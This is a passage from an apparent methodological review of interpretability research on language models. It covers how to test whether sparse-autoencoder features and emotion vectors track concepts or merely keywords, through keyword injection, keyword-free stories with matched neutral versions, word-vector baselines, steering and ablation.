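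A token can also be sufficient to activate a feature without being necessary. A feature might fire on "therefore" in a recipe and also on a proof that doesn't contain the word. Ma and colleagues tested paraphrases only for features that had passed the injection test. They did not test whether the 74% of features labeled token-driven in the main configurations also respond to reasoning expressed in other words. These features may fire when reasoning is absent and still detect it when it is present.

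A concept may also involve many features, none of which tracks it alone. For emotions, *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) reports an average of 3.3 features per layer for each emotion. Removing these features from the activations substantially changed how strongly the model predicted the emotion. Even if each feature in such a set has exceptions, the set as a whole may still represent the emotion.

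Ma and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They restrict their conclusions to single features selected by contrast and to the settings they studied. They do not rule out that some features respond to both a cue and reasoning, or that reasoning is represented nonlinearly or across many features. They recommend treating contrastive features as hypotheses to test. Their small steering trial concerns the model's output, so it does not settle what activates the features.

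### An injection test for a keyword group

A keyword group needs an injection test even more than a contrastive test, because its features were selected using particular tokens. The version of the injection test below adds the missing controls.

1. Collect texts that do not express the concept, and have people check them.
2. Insert one keyword into each text, with the same capitals and leading space as the token that admitted the feature. Decide on the positions in advance.
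3. Insert a held-out synonym into one copy of each text and an unrelated word of similar frequency into another, at the same positions.
4. Record how often the feature reaches half of its median activation on passages that do express the concept. Report activations at the inserted word and at later tokens separately.
5. Run the same test on a known word detector and on a feature that has already passed the sense and paraphrase tests.

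Firing rates are more informative here than Cohen's *d* alone because they measure how often the keyword activates a feature without the concept. The table shows four invented features.

| Keyword inserted | Synonym inserted | Unrelated word inserted | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 3% | 2% | The keyword alone is enough |
| 90% | 84% | 3% | A set of related words, or the concept they bring to mind |
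| 60% | 58% | 57% | Reacts to the disruption |
| 8% | 6% | 2% | Usually needs more than one word |

For a feature like the one in the last row, injecting longer phrases from its top passages can show whether it depends on a fixed expression, as feature 4010 does. More injection will not help with a feature like the one in the second row, because every emotion word adds both a form and a meaning to the text.

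## Testing the concept without the keyword

Keyword-free text conveys a concept without using its name, synonyms or inflected forms. This avoids a problem with injecting a keyword into text, which adds the word's meaning along with the word. If a feature for anger fires on a story about a man whose brother has stolen from him, and the story contains no word for anger, such a word can't have activated the feature. Another word in the story still could have, so the test also needs matched neutral text and an estimate of how well the remaining words alone predict the concept.

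### Writing stories and matched neutral versions

AIPsy-Affect, which Keeman released in April 2026, contains 480 short texts in four sets.

| Set | Texts | Content | What it helps to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword-free | 192 | Situations that evoke an intense emotion | Whether a feature needs emotion words |
| Matched neutral | 192 | The same scenes with nothing at stake | Whether it responds to the characters, objects or setting |
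| Moderate | 48 | Milder versions of the situations | Whether its activation rises with intensity |
| Vivid neutral | 48 | Detailed descriptions without emotion | Whether it responds to rich description |

The eight emotions are rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote four stories for each emotion in each of six kinds of situation, such as financial betrayal, medical failure and caring for a relative. Crossing emotions with situations helps reveal features that track the topic rather than the emotion. A feature for money trouble would fire on the financial stories whatever the emotion, while a feature for rage should fire on rage stories in all six situations.

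A rage story could not contain adjectives for anger such as "furious", "livid" or "seething", related forms such as "fury", or phrases such as "lost his temper". Keeman then searched the stories for words from an emotion lexicon, used a sentiment scorer to find emotional adjectives that the lexicon lacked, and rewrote any story with a problem. For a keyword group, the banned list should also include all the group's keywords and the top tokens of its features, as in the paraphrase test.

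Each neutral version keeps the characters, objects, setting, sentence structure and approximate length of the story it is paired with. In one rage story, a father learns from account papers that his brother has secretly emptied the fund for his daughter's education, and he hesitates over a phone call. In the neutral version, the papers show that the fund has grown and that six automatic deposits arrived over nine months, and the father updates a spreadsheet. The two texts are 82 and 81 words long.

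Matching removes many rival explanations, but the two versions still differ in some words. Only the first mentions withdrawals and a zero balance, so a feature for missing money would distinguish the two versions even if it didn't represent anger.

The other two sets also have gaps. The vivid texts describe scenes without conflict between people, such as a lathe cutting brass or a ship near the coast. They can show that a feature does not respond to rich detail, but not that it distinguishes anger from conflict. The moderate stories cover only three of the six situations and have no neutral versions of their own.

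### What the checks found

Keeman checked the texts with three automatic methods. The first was a lexicon that links about 14,000 words to emotions. It matched 6.0% of the words in the keyword-free stories and 7.1% in the neutral versions. It also did not distinguish the eight emotions, since six of its eight emotion scores did not differ significantly between the groups of stories, and the other two, anger and trust, differed only weakly.

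The second method, a sentiment scorer called VADER, did separate the keyword-free stories from the neutral ones. Keeman traced the difference to words for events, such as "death", "died" and "wrong", and found no emotion names among the strongly positive or negative words. The absence of emotion names confirms that the ban worked, but the event words show that the vocabulary of the two sets is not fully matched. Both methods use fixed word lists, and Keeman did not train a classifier on the stories' own words, which would have shown how much those words reveal.

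The third method was a small language model trained to classify emotions in Reddit comments. On average, it gave the keyword-free stories a 0.44 probability of being emotional, compared with 0.29 for the moderate stories and 0.24 for the neutral ones. But it classified the emotion correctly in only 5.2% of the keyword-free stories, compared with 82.5% of a separate set of keyword-rich texts.

Random guessing among the classifier's seven categories would give 14.3%, so a score of 5.2% points to a systematic error. If all the emotions together received an average of 0.44, "neutral" received about 0.56, so the classifier probably often chose it. Among the emotions, it favoured disgust. The 5.2% is therefore weak evidence of how clearly the stories convey their emotions. Independent human ratings could settle that question, but Keeman, who wrote all the stories, reports none.

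### Detecting emotion and telling emotions apart

An earlier set of 96 stories and 96 neutral versions gave much better results with larger models. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, trained probes on the activations of six models. The table gives their AUROC, which is the chance that a probe scores a random text from a category above a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. (Keeman compares the eight-emotion scores with 12.5%, but that is the chance level for accuracy.)

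| Model | Emotional or neutral, no keywords | Which emotion, with keywords | Which emotion, no keywords | Trained with keywords, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruct | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 |
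| Gemma-2-9B, instruct | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 |

The probes detected emotion perfectly, and telling the emotions apart was only slightly harder without keywords. Keeman also ran the emotion probe on 24 vivid but neutral texts, and it classified none of them as emotional, so rich description does not explain the perfect detection.

The last column matters most for keyword groups. Probes trained on keyword-rich text did noticeably worse on keyword-free stories than probes trained on keyword-free stories. Some of what the first set of probes learned from emotion words did not carry over to situations described without those words, especially in the smallest models. In four of the six models, activations also clustered more by text type than by emotion. But the keyword-rich texts came from a crowdsourced collection, so differences in style could explain part of both results.

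Keeman concludes that the study refutes the keyword-spotting explanation. The evidence against that explanation is good for emotion words but weaker for words in general, because Keeman describes no rule for keeping stories about the same situation in the same cross-validation fold. There are four stories for each combination of emotion and situation, so the probe could have learned the vocabulary of, say, one kind of loss from three of them and recognised it in the fourth. Testing on situations absent from the training data would prevent this.

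A probe can also combine thousands of dimensions of an activation vector, so its success shows that the model has the information, but not that a feature selected by keyword carries it.

### The vocabulary that remains

The main objection to keyword-free text is that banning a word leaves in the words that usually accompany it. Stories about grief mention funerals, photographs and empty chairs, and a model could learn that these words belong together without representing grief.

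The objection applies directly to Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion vectors. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, reprints their materials and describes their method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories for each of 171 emotions on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 in total. The prompt banned the emotion's name and direct synonyms, and told the writer to use actions, physical sensations, dialogue, thoughts and the setting instead. The vector for emotion *e* is

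$$\mathbf{v}_e = (\mathbf{I} - \mathbf{N}\mathbf{N}^{\top})(\bar{\mathbf{h}}_e - \bar{\mathbf{h}})$$

where **h̄**ₑ is the average activation over the emotion's stories and **h̄** is the average over all emotions. The columns of **N** are the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral dialogues, enough to cover half of the variance, and the first bracket removes them. The result is a direction in the model's activations, not an SAE feature, but it faces the same question about words and concepts.

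Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word vectors instead of a language model. A static vector is a fixed list of numbers for a word, learned from the words that tend to occur near it. Barenholtz averaged the vectors **s**(*w*) of all *n* words in a story and measured the average along an emotion direction **d**:

$$\mathbf{d}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{s}(w_k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{s}(w_k)$$

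The right-hand side shows that this is a word list with learned weights. Each word has a fixed score regardless of context, and word order makes no difference.

Sofroniew and colleagues did not release their stories, so Barenholtz used a replication by Foluso Ogunlana, who had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write stories for 12 emotions from the same prompt. Ogunlana discarded 493 of 1,300 texts, almost all because they named an emotion, which shows why every generated story needs checking. This left 709 stories and 98 neutral dialogues. The test stories covered topics absent from the training stories. The ranges cover three sets of static vectors.

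| Source of the emotion direction | AUROC | Stories matched to the right emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Average word vectors of the training stories | 0.84–0.88 | 41–51% |
| The vector for the emotion's name alone | 0.75–0.80 | 28–33% |
| Always choosing the most common emotion | 0.50 | 11% |

The second row is the most striking because its direction uses no stories. The vector for "grief" can identify a grief story that never contains the word, because other words in the story have similar vectors. The prompt's request for physical sensations may make this easier if many stories about fear mention racing hearts.

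The effect also appears in text that people wrote without such instructions. On Reddit comments with 27 emotion labels, the static vectors reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.82. Removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the AUROC by only about 0.01.

These results mean that identifying an emotion in keyword-free text is not enough to show that a model represents the emotion, but they do not show that models lack such representations. Barenholtz did not run a language model on the same emotion stories, so we don't know how far a model would exceed the baseline.

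In a parallel test that does allow a comparison, static vectors separated sentences about pain from control sentences with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the 25 language models in the original study. The static vectors were much worse at separating pain from intensely positive experiences (0.66 to 0.71), which all 25 models could do. Pairs that match in intensity but differ in meaning are therefore especially useful.

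### What averaged word vectors cannot imitate

Averaging vectors discards word order. "They thought the tumour had gone, but it had grown" and "They thought the tumour had grown, but it had gone" contain the same words, so they get the same score. If a feature for relief fires at the end of the second sentence but not the first, a weighted word list can't explain the difference.

Another method changes only one quantity in a prompt. In a test by Sofroniew and colleagues, a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol, a painkiller, says that the pain has gone, and asks for help getting more. The dose varies from an ordinary amount to a dangerous one. The prompt has 26 words, so changing the dose moves the average word vector by 1/26 of the difference between the two numbers' vectors. The same two numbers would cause exactly the same shift in a 26-word prompt about walking, so the shift cannot depend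 on whether 9,000 refers to milligrams or steps.

*From Stories to Features* (2026) repeats this test in three open models, adding ibuprofen and cough syrup, with a count of steps as the control. It scores each vector by its average change over the three drugs minus its change for steps, then shows the two highest-scoring vectors for each model next to one random direction. That comparison is too easy to pass, because they were chosen from a larger set of vectors. A fairer comparison would use the best two from an equally large set of random directions.

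A response that rises with the dose is strong evidence that the model has combined the number with the drug, but weaker evidence of emotion, because a feature for medical danger would respond the same way. Researchers can try to tell the two apart by varying quantities that matter emotionally but involve no medical danger, such as the number of days since a missing child last called.

### The replications in open models

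Hollowell repeated Sofroniew and colleagues' procedure on Gemma 2 27B, using 205,200 new stories from Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a hand-checked sample of 300 stories, 298 clearly conveyed the intended emotion and none contained its name.

The replication includes its own test of the vocabulary explanation. Hollowell built emotion vectors by averaging Gemma's embeddings, from before the model had processed any context, over the same stories. The table shows how well the two main directions of variation among the vectors matched human ratings of 45 emotions for valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how activated a person feels).

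| Source of the vectors | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged embeddings | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Layer 31 of 46 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, original study | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Much of the valence pattern is already present in the words, while most of the arousal pattern appears only after processing. But the arousal result is less stable. Arousal did not align consistently with the second direction in earlier layers, or when Hollowell used only 27 emotions, so Hollowell does not count the result as replicated.

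The correlation with arousal also depends on which model wrote the stories. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) had two models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, write stories and then ran both models on both sets. The best correlation with arousal in any layer was 0.41 to 0.45 for Gemma's stories and 0.17 to 0.21 for Apertus's. The correlation with valence peaked between 0.72 and 0.83 for every pairing of model and story set. Since both models had higher arousal correlations on Gemma's stories, the difference probably comes from the text. A keyword-free test should therefore use stories from at least two writers.

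Hollowell also ran the vectors on 47,274 documents from other sources and examined the 20 documents that most activated each vector. Only 148 of these 3,420 results contained the emotion's name, and the strongest activation fell on the name in just nine of those 148.

This rules out that the vectors detect only the emotions' names. It is weaker evidence that they detect more than emotion vocabulary, because a document full of "scared" counts as keyword-free for the "afraid" vector, even though the "scared" and "afraid" vectors are almost identical (cosine 0.987). The 3,420 results also came from only 723 different documents, so many are repeats.

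For 90 of the 171 vectors, the highest activation fell on an uninformative token (a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the"). Often it was the digit in a placeholder for a person's name, such as "NAME_1". Random directions peaked on uninformative tokens even more often, about 66% of the time, so this is partly a general property of extreme activations. Even when a vector's strongest token was uninformative, the surrounding passage was usually emotional, as it should be for an emotion vector.

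This supports the earlier concern that a keyword search can miss features that respond to whole passages, because their strongest token may be a digit or a full stop.

The passages may also share something narrower than the emotion, such as a racing heart. The 320 top results from sixteen vectors for fear-related emotions contained only 72 different peaks. Hollowell says that at these extremes the vectors behave like a single racing-heart detector. Adding common bodily signs to the banned list for some of the stories would show whether a feature depends on them.

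### Where to read the activation

Without a keyword, researchers have no obvious place to measure and have to choose one. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) uses the final token of each passage, while other studies use an average or a position after the story.

| Position | Used by | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Final token of the passage | Jeong | The feature may have fired earlier and stopped |
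| Average from the 50th token onwards | Hollowell | In an 80-word story, this discards about half of the text |
| Colon before the model's answer | Keeman | The model is about to name an emotion |
| Strongest token anywhere | Hollowell, for the document search | Peaks often fall on uninformative tokens |

The colon is a poor position for separating words from concepts. Keeman's prompt asked the model to classify the story's emotion, so a feature that helps the model output the word "grief" could fire at the colon even though the story doesn't contain that word. Removing the two worked examples from the prompt hardly changed the scores in one model, but that model still had to produce an emotion label.

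The choice of position can affect the results considerably. When Jeong varied eight details of a related method, including position, the correlation between the resulting emotion patterns fell to about 0.02 to 0.03 in two models. The emotion vectors came from stories the models generated themselves, and the figures do not show how much of the change was due to position alone.

The best place to start testing a keyword group is the point in a story where the emotion becomes clear. Researchers can find this point by showing readers the story one sentence at a time and asking when they can identify the emotion. In the story about the education fund, it might be when the father sees his brother's signature. A left-to-right model can't respond to the betrayal before then.

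The main measure can then be the feature's average activation from there to the end, compared with its average over the same number of final tokens in the neutral version. The SAE should encode each token separately before the averaging, because it was trained on single tokens. Reporting the activation on the final token as well would show whether the response lasts. Researchers should settle these choices using stories they do not use in the test.

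### Running the test

1. Ban the concept's name, its synonyms and inflected forms, the group's keywords, and the top tokens of its features.
2. Write stories about several situations for the target emotion and for other emotions, using at least two writers.
3. Write a neutral version of each story with the same characters, objects, structure and length.
4. Ask readers who don't know the intended emotion to identify it, and to confirm that the neutral versions convey none.
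5. Train two baselines to separate the stories from their neutral versions, one on word counts and one on averaged static vectors. Test each on situations that were absent from its training data.
6. Measure the feature on the same test pairs and credit it only with what exceeds the better baseline.

The word-count baseline can pick up details of these particular stories, and the static-vector baseline can generalise to words that did not appear in training. Averaging the model's own embeddings, as Hollowell did, adds a third baseline that uses the same tokens as the feature.

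A simple score for step 6 is the share of pairs in which the emotional version gets the higher value:

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,q(x_j) > q(x'_j)\,], \qquad E = W_{\text{feature}} - W_{\text{baseline}}$$

Here *x*ⱼ is a story, *x*′ⱼ is its neutral version, and *q* is either the feature's average activation or the baseline's score. Ties count as half, including when a feature is inactive on both texts.

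Suppose a feature ranks 22 of AIPsy-Affect's 24 rage pairs correctly and the baseline ranks 19 correctly, so the excess *E* is 0.125. If the two differ on only five pairs, with the feature right on four and the baseline right on one, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 37.5% of the time. With ten times as many pairs and the same proportions, the split would be 40 to 10, which would be hard to attribute to chance.

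This standard is deliberately strict. The baseline is trained on labelled stories and the feature is not, so a conceptual feature can score lower than the baseline. If the baseline gets every pair right, no feature can exceed it, and the test needs harder pairs, such as pairs that differ only in word order or in one quantity.

A feature that beats the baseline may still represent something broader than the target emotion. The table shows how often four invented anger features fire on different types of keyword-free text.

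| Anger stories | Neutral versions | Stories about other emotions | Vivid neutral texts | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3% | 3% | 2% | Does not respond without the banned words |
| 82% | 80% | 79% | 76% | Responds to narrative or detailed text |
| 80% | 6% | 77% | 5% | Responds to emotional events in general |
| 81% | 7% | 9% | 4% | Responds to anger or to the vocabulary around it |

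The baseline matters most for a feature like the one in the last row, because it shows whether the surrounding vocabulary is enough to explain the pattern. For that comparison, the baseline should also be tested on separating anger stories from stories about other emotions. A feature labelled "anger" would fail if it showed the pattern in the third row, but a feature in Lan and colleagues' group would pass, because that group's label is emotion in general.

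## What steering and ablation add

Steering adds a feature's direction to the model's activations, and ablation removes it. Unlike the tests so far, which measure how a feature responds to changes in the text, both measure how the model responds when the feature itself is changed. They can show that a feature affects what the model writes, but a feature that only detects a word can do that too, so such an effect doesn't show that the feature represents a concept.

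### How a word detector can change behaviour

Galichin and colleagues and Ma and colleagues steered reasoning features with the same formula:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \gamma f_i^{\max}\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here *f*ᵢ^max is the feature's highest activation on reasoning text and γ is the steering strength. If later layers passed the added vector on unchanged, the score of token *t* would rise by about γ*f*ᵢ^max(**d**ᵢ · **u**ₜ), where **u**ₜ is the token's output vector. A feature that detects "wait" may also point towards the output vector for "wait", so steering it can make the model write the word more often.

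Ma and colleagues point out that making "wait" more likely can by itself change how the model appears to reason. The model continues from its own text, and in reasoning text "wait" often comes before a recheck of the last step. Suppose an answer has 100 sentences of 20 tokens each, and steering raises the number that start with "wait" from 2 to 10. If each extra "wait" leads to 60 tokens of checking, the answer grows by 480 tokens, or 24%. The checking may even correct mistakes, but the feature only supplied the word "wait", and the model could already check its work after that word.

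A steering effect is therefore evidence that a feature matters, but not evidence about what it represents. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, cite a finding by Arad and colleagues that features that score highly for their response to input rarely score highly for their effect on output. Steering success also depends partly on vocabulary. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the weight a direction gives to the target token predicted which concepts were steerable, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models.

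### Two steering results on reasoning

The two studies tested their features on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| | Galichin and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | Gemma-3-12B-Instruct |
| Features | Ten of the 46 chosen with ReasonScore and by hand | The three with the highest Cohen's *d* |
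| Strength γ | 2, after trying 1 to 8 | 2 |
| AIME, unsteered | 53.3% | 26.7% |
| AIME, steered | 56.7% to 66.7% | 10.0% to 26.7% |
| GPQA, unsteered | 50.0% | 37.9% |
| GPQA, steered | 46.5% to 54.0% | 13.6% to 33.3% |

The best AIME result in the first column came from steering a feature labelled as uncertainty, which raised the number of problems solved from 16 to 20. Even if steering fixed four problems and broke none, a four-to-none split in either direction would occur by chance 12.5% of the time. This result is also the best of seven printed. Galichin and colleagues had first steered all 46 features on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and kept the nine that helped most, plus one that shortened answers.

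Six of the seven features improved scores on all three benchmarks when steered, which is harder to attribute to chance. But the paper reports the same unsteered scores twice, once as a majority vote over four answers and once as single-answer accuracy. If they are single-answer scores, voting rather than steering could explain some of the gains.

The "wait" explanation doesn't fit the best feature well, because steering with it produced shorter answers than no steering on all three benchmarks. On AIME, answers averaged 12,000 tokens with steering and 12,400 without. The abstract reports the largest accuracy gains together with the largest length increases, but on each benchmark the two came from different features.

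Ma and colleagues found no improvement. They describe the changes as minimal or negative, though a fall from 37.9% to 13.6% on GPQA is large. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so the steered model probably often failed to give a usable answer. They tested only one nonzero strength, and a multiplier that suits one model and SAE may be far too strong for another. Even a genuine reasoning feature could harm performance when steered at twice its highest natural activation.

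Neither result refutes the other, because the models, features and feature-selection methods all differed. The results also don't show whether the features represent reasoning, and Ma and colleagues themselves say that steering performance is not a reliable indicator of this.

### What one steering strength can miss

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen show that steering a feature at a single strength can mislead. In Qwen3-1.7B, the examples that most strongly activated one feature contained disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Strongly amplifying the feature reduced this to zero. At half that strength, the model often wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead, though only a minority of those samples were fully coherent. The result was cleaner for a feature in Gemma-2-2B, where steering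 replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we".

The activation label may still correctly describe what makes the feature fire. It just doesn't predict what amplifying the feature will do.

Standard checks for broken text can also miss damage. Detectors for loops and abnormal length found no degeneration in some samples whose vocabulary was only a third as diverse as normal. For keyword groups, this means steered text that keeps repeating a few emotion words could pass those checks and look like strong evidence of emotion.

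### Ablating word detectors

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* shows that ablating a word detector often affects the model's output, so conceptual features are not the only ones with causal effects. The study subtracted *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢ from the activation wherever a single-token feature fired, then recorded the change in the model's score for that token. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, the score fell significantly more than it did after ablating other features of similar strength.

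Most effects were small. Ablating features for content nouns lowered the score by 0.063 on average, which reduces the odds of the token by about 6%. Ablating features for numbers lowered it by 0.522. The study measured the score at the positions where the feature fired. A word detector fires on the word itself, where the model is predicting what comes next, so the test mostly measures whether the model would repeat the word, not whether it understands the sentence without the feature.

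Some of the fall may also come from how the study selected these features. It chose directions close to a token's input embedding, and many models use the same vectors for input and output, so removing such a direction directly lowers the token's score. However, the effect remained significant in eight of nine settings even compared with removing other features equally close to an embedding.

The effect depends on depth. With the GemmaScope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, the average fall grew from 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers to 0.262 in the last. Early ablations caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption in later layers as late ones did, and the study concludes that early features mainly affect later processing while late features shape the output directly. But if the totals sum disruption across layers, much of the difference could come from the number of layers that follow the ablation.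 In a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter has about 22 layers after it, while a layer in the last quarter has two or three.

The SAE family seems to matter too. After ablation, the token stayed within twice its original rank for 96% to 98% of LlamaScope features, compared with 62% to 91% for GemmaScope and 68% for BatchTopK SAEs. This difference could come from the models, because the study used LlamaScope only with Llama-based models and the other two families only with Gemma models, although the abstract presents the contrast as being on the same base model. Comparisons within Gemma did find differences between SAEs, so it makes sense to repeat an ablation when changing dictionaries.

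A weak effect from suppressing one feature doesn't prove that the feature is unimportant, because other features may serve the same function. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen could suppress any one of three features without spoiling the model's recipes, but suppressing all three left sentences full of placeholders. The joint change was nearly twice as large as each single change at the same setting, so part of the damage may come from its size. For a keyword group, researchers should ablate the features both separately and together, keeping the total size of the change the same.

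### Ablation with the word held constant

Ablation reveals more about meaning when the word stays the same and only its sense changes. Ait Hou and Hwa did this in GPT-2 with 53 ambiguous words. At the ambiguous word, they replaced the activations of selected neurons in all layers at once with those neurons' averages over the dataset. They measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts a text less well. Specificity is the absolute difference between the perplexity changes for the two senses.

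| Neurons ablated | Specificity | Change for sense A | Change for sense B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense B | 2.52 | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Selective for sense A | 0.66 | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Random | 0.32 | −0.64 | −0.32 |
| Sense-blind | 0.24 | −0.07 | +0.17 |

The result for sense B is clear, but the result for sense A is less convincing because ablating random neurons changed perplexity on the same sentences by more, in the opposite direction. A separate test supports the distinction. Ablating sense-selective neurons lowered the model's accuracy at telling senses apart by 8 percentage points, from a baseline of 73%, while ablating sense-blind neurons lowered it by less than 1 point.

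In models of up to 345 million parameters, ablating sense-selective neurons changed the output distribution 3 to 5 times as much as ablating the other groups, but in models of 12 to 13 billion parameters it changed the distribution only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much.

This design can rule out a detector that ignores meaning, but not one that responds to a single word in a single sense. Neurons that respond to "bank" only in its financial sense could produce the same pattern even if they played no part in sentences about lenders or loans.

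### Removing the feature or rewording the text

Another check compares ablating a feature with removing from the text whatever the feature supposedly detects. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to recognise AI-written text from SAE features and measured how much each feature contributed to the classifier's score. They then gave a language model the feature's description and asked it to reword the document to remove only that feature.

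The two effects correlated at 0.36 to 0.62 for a broad collection of texts and 0.69 to 0.81 for academic peer reviews. Such agreement supports a feature's description and its importance to the classifier, but the description may simply name a word. Among the most important features for peer reviews, one fires on "thorough" and another on "potential". Removing the "thorough" feature divides the classifier's odds of AI authorship by about 2.7.

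Rewording is also less precise than ablation. In one setting, it changed the other features almost as much as the targeted ones (0.22 versus 0.25 on a normalised scale).

Ablation would be more useful for a keyword group if researchers first reworded the text to remove the keyword but keep the concept. Suppose the model reads "It made her blood boil" and predicts what the character does next. A feature that detects only the word "furious" doesn't activate on this sentence, so ablating it changes nothing. If ablating a feature makes an angry reaction less likely, that feature contributes to the prediction even without its keyword. Repeating the ablation on neutral stories shows whether the effect is specific to anger.

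### Designs that separate word from concept

Steering can also discriminate between the two readings if the experiment blocks or imitates the effect of the keyword.

| Design | If the feature only promotes a word | If it promotes the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the keywords from the output | Most of the effect disappears | Much of the effect remains |
| Measure synonyms and other languages | They change little beyond what similar word vectors explain | They change in the expected direction |
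| Boost or insert the keyword instead | This has a similar effect | Steering does more |
| Steer with features for frequency-matched words | These have a similar effect | The keyword features do more |

**Banning the keywords.** Galichin and colleagues banned their ten keywords without steering, and separately steered without a ban. Combining the two would give the share of the steering effect that survives:

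$$S = \frac{Y_{\text{steered, banned}} - Y_{\text{unsteered, banned}}}{Y_{\text{steered, free}} - Y_{\text{unsteered, free}}}$$

Here *Y* is the outcome, such as the share of generated stories that readers recognise as angry. If steering raises that share from 10% to 70% without a ban and from 8% to 14% with one, *S* is 0.1, and most of the effect depends on the keywords. The unsteered run needs the same ban because a ban alone can reduce performance, as it did when AIME accuracy fell to 20.0%.

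The model may switch from "furious" to "irate", so a second run should ban synonyms too. A low *S* is less conclusive than a high one because a model that reasons in writing may need words like "wait" to change course, so banning them could block the effect of a genuine backtracking feature.

**Measuring synonyms and translations.** "Furious" and "livid" have similar output vectors, so a direction that promotes one will usually promote the other. As a baseline, researchers can steer along the output vector of "furious", scaled to raise that word's score as much as the feature does. If the feature raises the score of "livid" by 2.4 and the baseline raises it by 0.9, the similarity between the output vectors doesn't explain the remaining 1.5.

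Researchers should repeat the steering test at several strengths. The mathematical analysis in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) predicts that the probabilities of off-target tokens peak earlier than those of target tokens, so a synonym's probability may already be falling while the keyword's is still rising. When the prompt is in German, steering with an anger feature should make the German text angrier, while steering with a feature that only detects the English token might insert "furious" or do little. Banning the usual German words for anger guards against mistaking a feature that links a word to its translations for one that represents the concept.

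The simplest way to imitate steering is to boost the keyword's score by a constant at every step, without changing the activations. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) does this with lists of characteristic words. In its tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a constant of 1.5 worked best. A smaller one had too little effect, and larger ones favoured words that did not fit the context. For a fair comparison, the boosted model should write the keyword about as often as the steered one. Fang and colleagues' test, described earlier, in which they raised keyword scores directly, is a simple version of this comparison.

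*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that subtracting a concept's contribution lowers the scores of some tokens but raises the scores of tokens that point the opposite way. For example, suppressing a publishing concept promoted "problem" and "breakpoints". Subtracting only the positive contributions avoids this.

Features selected with unrelated words of similar frequency are a better control than random directions, because feature directions can disrupt a model more than random ones, regardless of what they represent. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found placeholder text in 7 of 72 samples when they suppressed three features together, but in only 6 of 2,400 when they used random directions that distorted the activations equally. If steering these control features by the same amount lengthens answers or raises accuracy just as much, the original result is little evidence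 about the concept.

In all four designs, the person or model judging the output should not know which text was steered. Wang and colleagues also told their judge not to reward lexical copying. Masking the keywords before judging is safer, because the judge then cannot reward them.

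## Reaching a verdict on the whole group

Steering and ablation measure what a feature does to the output, so the main evidence for what it detects comes from tests that change the input text. Researchers can combine those tests into a verdict on each feature and then test the group separately, because a group can look conceptual even when none of its features are, or track a concept that no single feature tracks.

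### From test results to a verdict

| Keyword without the concept | Held-out synonyms and word forms | Keyword-free text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually fires | Silent | Silent | Token detector |
| Fires or silent | Fires | Silent | Word-family or synonym detector |
| Fires or silent | Fires | Fires, but does not beat the word baselines | Detector of associated vocabulary |
| Silent | Fires | Fires, beats the word baselines and is silent on other concepts | Concept within the range tested |
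| Any other pattern | Any other pattern | Any other pattern, or too few texts | Undecided |

"Silent" means firing no more often than on unrelated text. A feature that fires only when its keyword has a particular sense or appears in a fixed phrase can be silent in the first column, but it still depends on the word and belongs in the top row. A feature that fires on the keyword alone and also beats the baselines stays undecided, because it may respond to both the word and the concept.

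Paraphrases and translations show how far the "range tested" extends. If an anger feature passes every test in English but fails on checked German translations, the verdict covers only English.

### Which tests to run first

The keyword counts and token concentrations come first because they need no new text. They show which features depend on one word, but they can't settle whether any feature is lexical or conceptual.

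If only one new test is possible, keyword-free text is the best choice. AIPsy-Affect already provides such text, a single run through the model covers every feature, and a detector for an emotion word has nothing in the text to respond to. The next test should use text that contains the keyword without the concept, since the two tests together cover both requirements for a conceptual feature. Held-out synonyms mainly help to sort the failures into types. Translation and steering can come later, because translation needs speakers of other languages and steering rarely changes the verdict.

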